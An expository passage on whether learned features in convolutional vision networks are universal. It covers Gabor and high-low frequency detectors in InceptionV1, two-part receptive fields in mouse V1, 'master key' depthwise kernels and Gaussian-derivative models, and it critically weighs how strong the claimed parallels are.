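The first layer has 64 filters of 7 × 7 pixels. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, count 28 of them, or 44 per cent, as Gabor filters. The blog Dynamically Typed, in *Distill: Early Vision in CNNs*, puts the combined share of Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors, which respond where one colour meets a nearly complementary one, at 85 per cent. Together, these figures imply that about 41 per cent of the filters detect colour contrast and 15 per cent fit neither family. Olah and colleagues found that the same two families dominated the first layer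 of every vision model they had looked at.

The Gabor filters almost always come in pairs with opposite signs. Under Ringach's folded phase, both members of a pair would count as the same shape, so the layer has fewer than 28 distinct Gabor shapes. Some second-layer units, which Olah and colleagues call "complex Gabors" after complex cells, add both members of a pair. The second layer also contains Gabor-like, colour-contrast, low-frequency and hatched-texture units, among others. In the third layer, about a quarter of the units detect single lines, and others detect tiny curves and corners.

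Olah and colleagues sorted the units into families by eye. For each unit, they looked at synthetic images that excite it, the photographs that excite it most, and its strongest connections to the layers before and after. They studied some units in detail and spent a few minutes on others. They describe the families as "ad-hoc, human defined", and suspect that some are real groupings while many are only convenient.

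Dey and colleagues tried to find the same properties automatically. They recorded a layer's responses to a million photographs, each at one random position, and used independent component analysis to split the responses into 16 components. For each component they generated a series of images showing what changes along it. In both of the first two layers they found components for the frequency, orientation and phase of stripes and for four colour contrasts, all of which they had expected.

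But they had taken these expectations from the catalogue and judged by eye whether an image series showed them. They warn that people notice the changes they are looking for. The choice of method also matters. In a test on 28 artificial Gabor filters with known properties, independent component analysis recovered frequency, orientation and phase, principal component analysis missed orientation, and two other methods recovered none of these.

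### High-low frequency detectors

Gabor filters and colour contrasts were familiar before anyone drew up the catalogue, so a unit type that nobody expected is a better test of universality. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert et al., 2021) describes one such type. In InceptionV1's fourth layer, 15 of the 256 units (about 6 per cent) respond to fine texture on one side of their receptive field and coarse, smooth patterns on the other.

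The photographs that most excite these units often show a sharp, textured object in front of a blurred background, such as a hummingbird's head or the lattice of a microphone. The units can also respond away from object boundaries, for example to the text of a watermark. To measure their tuning, Schubert and colleagues generated images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, then varied the orientation of the border and the ratio of the two frequencies. Each unit preferred a limited range of orientations, and together the units covered all 360 degrees.

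The weights show how the units work. Their strongest inputs fall into two groups, one responding to fine patterns and the other to coarse ones, mostly regardless of orientation. Call the activity of these groups $H$ and $L$. A unit that prefers fine texture on the left then computes roughly

$$r=\max\big(0,\;(H_{\text{left}}-H_{\text{right}})+(L_{\text{right}}-L_{\text{left}})\big).$$

If fine texture covers both sides, the terms cancel and the response is 0. With fine texture on the left ($H_{\text{left}}=1$) and a coarse pattern on the right ($L_{\text{right}}=1$), the response is 2. The mirror image gives −2, which the ReLU sets to 0. Units in the next layer add detectors with opposite preferences, so they respond to a border whichever side has the fine texture. Of the 20 next-layer units with the strongest connections to these detectors, eight help to detect boundaries.

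Schubert and colleagues found similar units in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a version of ResNet-50, always between 29 and 33 per cent of the way through the network. The agreement in depth is less precise than the percentages suggest, because each of AlexNet's seven layers accounts for 14 percentage points. The detectors are in the second layer of AlexNet but two layers higher in InceptionV1. Schubert and colleagues also searched for a type already known from InceptionV1 and displayed each unit they found beside its closest counterpart there. This procedure is suited to finding similarities but not to counting how often a network lacks them.

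### Two-part receptive fields in mouse V1

Five years later, a study found something similar in the mouse brain, although it was not designed to test the prediction. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) asked how much an image can change before a V1 neuron stops responding strongly. They showed awake mice 5,100 ImageNet photographs and recorded thousands of neurons in the upper layers of V1 by two-photon calcium imaging, in which a fluorescent protein brightens when a neuron is active.

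They then trained a convolutional network to predict the responses. Across 33,714 neurons from 14 mice, the median correlation between predicted and recorded responses was 0.71 after correction for noise. They used this "digital twin" to compute the image that should excite each neuron most, then 20 images that should each produce at least 85 per cent of that response while differing from one another as much as possible. The next day they showed these images to the same neurons.

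The neurons' response to the varied images was 75 per cent of their response to the best image, somewhat below the model's 85 per cent. Random alterations of the best image produced only 55 per cent of the response to the varied images, even though they were closer to the best image than any of the 20 varied images were. The neurons' tolerance is therefore for particular changes, and the recordings confirm this independently of the model.

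For many neurons the changes followed a pattern that neither simple nor complex cells show. One part of the receptive field needed a fixed pattern in a fixed place, while the other responded to many different crops of one texture. Ding and colleagues tested this description with images that combined a fixed part with random texture crops. These images produced 86 per cent of the response to the original varied images, compared with 31 per cent for images that filled the whole field with texture. In 76.5 per cent of neurons, the texture part preferred higher spatial frequencies than the fixed part.

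To test whether this makes the neurons sensitive to object boundaries, Ding and colleagues took the outlines of birds from photographs and filled the bird and the background with gratings. They found that 99.1 per cent of neurons preferred an image with a boundary to a single grating, and 39.2 per cent preferred a boundary defined by spatial frequency alone. By contrast, 83.3 per cent of simulated simple cells preferred a single grating. The figures for the neurons come from the digital twin, so the evidence for sensitivity to frequency boundaries is weaker than the evidence for the two-part fields.

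In one paragraph of their discussion, Ding and colleagues note the parallel with high-low frequency detectors and suggest that brains and networks may share this feature for detecting boundaries. The abstract of the 2025 preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, suggested more broadly that "universal visual representations govern both biological and artificial systems". The published abstract omits this claim.

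The weaker wording fits the evidence better. The network's detectors respond to almost any fine texture on one side and almost any coarse pattern on the other, whereas the mouse neurons are more selective. Replacing the fixed part with random patches of photographs cut their response to 55 per cent, and swapping in another neuron's texture cut it to 74 per cent. The frequency bias appears in most of the mouse neurons but in only 6 per cent of the units in InceptionV1's fourth layer. The study also did not measure the network's units and the neurons with the same procedure.

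Units in the fourth layer of InceptionV1 resemble neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) of the mouse, which also undermines any simple pairing of layers with areas. Nor can the mouse be substituted for the macaque. Fu, Pierzchlewicz and colleagues report in *Heterogeneous orientation tuning in the primary visual cortex of mice* that orientation tuning varies across the receptive fields of mouse V1 neurons, unlike in the Gabor-like fields of primates.

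The nearest parallel in macaques concerns blur. Physiologists had used simple shapes to find blur-selective neurons in macaque cortex, so Entezari and Bair (2019) showed the same shapes to AlexNet. Many units were selective for blur, and one prominent group responded to boundaries between sharp and blurred regions.

### A few shapes in millions of depthwise kernels

Olah's group compared units by what excites them. Other researchers have compared the weights themselves and found even more regularity in depthwise-separable networks, which split each convolution into two steps. A depthwise step applies a separate small kernel to each channel, and a 1 × 1 convolution then mixes the channels at each position. For 96 input and 96 output channels, an ordinary layer with 7 × 7 filters needs 7 × 7 × 96 × 96 = 451,584 weights, while the separable version needs 7 × 7 × 96 + 96 × 96 = 13,920.

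In *Unveiling the Unseen*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) collected more than a million trained depthwise kernels of 7 × 7 pixels and as many of 5 × 5. They subtracted each kernel's mean, scaled it to unit length, and trained an autoencoder to compress it into a single number between 0 and 1 and reconstruct it from that number. When they drew the reconstructions in order of this number, they found segments with distinct patterns, which they labelled by hand. The main patterns were ON-centre and OFF-centre shapes, crosses, and light-dark pairs, which resemble a difference of Gaussians and its derivatives.

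A kernel counted as belonging to a cluster if its cosine distance from the best reconstruction was below 0.3 for 7 × 7 kernels. The share that passed varied between networks:

| Network with 7 × 7 kernels | ImageNet accuracy | Kernels in a cluster |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2, tiny | 83.0% | 97.3% |
| ConvNeXt, tiny | 82.1% | 95.2% |
| ConvNeXtV2, huge | 86.3% | 82.1% |
| HorNet, tiny | 82.8% | 80.7% |
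| MogaNet, small | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| ConvMixer | 80.1% | 56.6% |

A distance of 0.3 means a correlation of 0.7, so a shape can match a kernel while explaining only 0.7² = 49 per cent of the kernel's variance. That is a loose standard, but pure noise would rarely meet it. The correlation between a random 7 × 7 kernel and any one fixed pattern has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so 0.7 is nearly five standard deviations from zero. Smooth random kernels would pass much more often, so they are a better control.

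Subtracting the mean also hides whether a kernel has a surround, the same problem that arose with the LGN-CNN's single filter. The weights (0, 1, 0), which have no surround, become (−⅓, ⅔, −⅓), so the method cannot distinguish a blurring kernel from a centre-surround one.

Later papers made stronger claims. *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, by Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues, argues from networks trained on various datasets and domains that deep depthwise filters stay general instead of specialising for particular classes. In *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* (2025), Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues reduce most of the thousands of filters in such networks to the form $ax+b$, where $x$ is one of just eight filters, $a$ scales it and $b$ is a constant added to every weight. Because of this constant, blurring and centre-surround kernels can again count as versions of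 one filter.

In *Neural Echos*, Babaiee and colleagues present depthwise kernels as replicating the receptive fields of the mammalian retina. But a kernel deep in a network acts on another unit's responses, not on light. An ON-centre kernel applied to a channel that detects eyes, for example, would respond to an isolated eye.

### The Gaussian-derivative account

*Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, by the vision theorist Tony Lindeberg and his colleagues, models the eight filters as Gaussians and their derivatives, adapted to a pixel grid. A ConvNeXt network performed almost as well with these idealised filters as with learned ones. This is stronger evidence than a visual match, because it shows that the details the formula leaves out contribute little to the network's performance.

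Each derivative across the stripes adds one stripe. A Gaussian has a single bump, its first derivative has a light and a dark side, and its second derivative has three stripes. The family has a simple rule for tilt:

$$\partial_\theta G=\cos\theta\,\partial_xG+\sin\theta\,\partial_yG.$$

A horizontal and a vertical derivative filter can therefore produce an edge detector of any tilt, provided that both act on the same input.

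These functions can also be plotted in Ringach's plane. The Gabor function that best fits the second derivative of a round Gaussian lies at about $n_x=0.37$, $n_y=0.24$, below the line $n_x=n_y$, whereas macaque cells lie near or above it. The kernels' simplest shapes are therefore too short along their stripes to describe typical macaque simple cells with several stripes. Stretching the Gaussian along the stripes would correct this.

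Lindeberg (2025), in *On sources to variabilities of simple cells in the primary visual cortex*, uses stretched Gaussians of this kind and gives a reason why V1 should contain them in many variants. An object casts a different image when it moves closer or turns, and the visual system has to match its responses to the two views. For a change of size, the Gaussian derivatives do this exactly. If $I'$ is the image $I$ enlarged by a factor $s$, then

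$$s\sigma\,\partial_x\big(G_{s\sigma}*I'\big)(x)=\sigma\,\partial_x\big(G_{\sigma}*I\big)(x/s).$$

When an object doubles in size, a receptive field twice as wide responds as the original did before. Lindeberg uses similar arguments about viewing angle and motion to predict that simple cells vary in seven properties: size, orientation, elongation, a fourth spatial property, preferred direction, preferred speed and duration.

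The equation for size holds for any shape, including a Gabor function, as long as every size of it is present. The case for Gaussians therefore depends on further assumptions. Smoothing twice with a Gaussian is the same as smoothing once with a wider Gaussian, so later stages can compute coarse fields from fine ones. Because of this, Lindeberg offers an alternative prediction, in which V1 represents only the finest scale at each point. The two versions predict different ranges of receptive-field size, which recordings could test.

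### Why the shapes cannot mark a layer as early vision

Lindeberg's theory concerns the first layers of a visual system. Babaiee and colleagues found the kernel shapes in every depthwise layer they examined, including the deepest, but they did not analyze the first layer, which in these networks is an ordinary convolution with Gabor-like filters. The evidence for shapes said to resemble early vision therefore excludes the layer most comparable to V1.

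*Efficient CNN Architecture Design Guided by Visualization* (2022) had already described similar kernels at various depths. In several depthwise networks, Gaussian-like kernels appear in layers that reduce the image's resolution and in the last depthwise layer. Blurring before reducing resolution prevents fine patterns from turning into false coarse ones, a problem that can arise wherever a network skips positions. A Gaussian kernel in such a layer is therefore better evidence that the network is reducing this distortion than that it works like a retina.

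These shapes occur at all depths, so finding them in a layer does not show whether the layer resembles the retina, V1 or another early stage of the visual system. The pattern of pixels that drives a unit is a better guide because it reflects the computations of all the preceding layers.

### Shared images, shared designs and selective matching

Shared images could explain much of the recurrence without assuming that vision has one best solution. InceptionV1 and the networks in the table learned from ImageNet, and Ding and colleagues also used ImageNet photographs for their mice. Olah and colleagues suspect that detectors of parting fur exist because ImageNet contains so many dogs. High-low frequency detectors could likewise reflect photographers' habit of focusing on a subject and letting the background blur. Schubert and colleagues found candidates for the same detectors in an AlexNet trained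 on Places, a collection of scenes, but people took those photographs too, so the same habit could explain them.

Shared images do not fully explain why the same filter types recur, because eyes, like cameras, focus at one distance at a time, and mice have not seen ImageNet. If shared images did fully explain it, the recurrence would still be a real regularity, but it would reflect properties of photographs.

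The role of network design is easier to demonstrate. Babaiee and colleagues found no recognisable structure in random samples of kernels from ordinary networks such as VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, although these were also trained on ImageNet. This is probably because an ordinary filter spreads its spatial pattern over many input channels, so no single slice has to be meaningful, whereas a depthwise kernel filters one channel by itself. The clusters are therefore universal only within one family of designs.

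Small kernels also leave little room for variety. Near its middle, any smooth kernel is approximately

$$k(x,y)\approx k_0+ax+by+cx^2+dxy+ey^2.$$

Subtracting the mean from a smooth kernel removes the constant and leaves either a slope, which looks like a first derivative, or a curved surface, which looks like a centre-surround field or a second derivative. Smoothness alone therefore predicts most of the shapes in the catalogue of kernels, but not that they form separate clusters. Smooth kernels in general would slope at every angle, while the labelled clusters slope along the horizontal and vertical axes.

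Sorting by eye adds the risk of selective matching. Suppose a catalogue has 50 families, and each has an independent one-in-twenty chance of superficially resembling some type of neuron in the literature. The probability of at least one match is then $1-0.95^{50}$, or 92 per cent. Reports of matches are weak evidence without a count of the families that failed to match. This problem affects the recordings by Ding and colleagues less, since they were not looking for high-low frequency detectors, but they drew the parallel with networks after seeing the results.

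A fair test would apply the same procedure to the network and the mouse neurons. Researchers could generate varied images that excite each of the 256 units in InceptionV1's fourth layer, do the same for an untrained copy, fit the same two-part description, and compare the results with those from the mouse neurons. If the other 241 units had two-part fields as often as the 15 high-low frequency detectors, the resemblance to mouse V1 would not be specific to those detectors.
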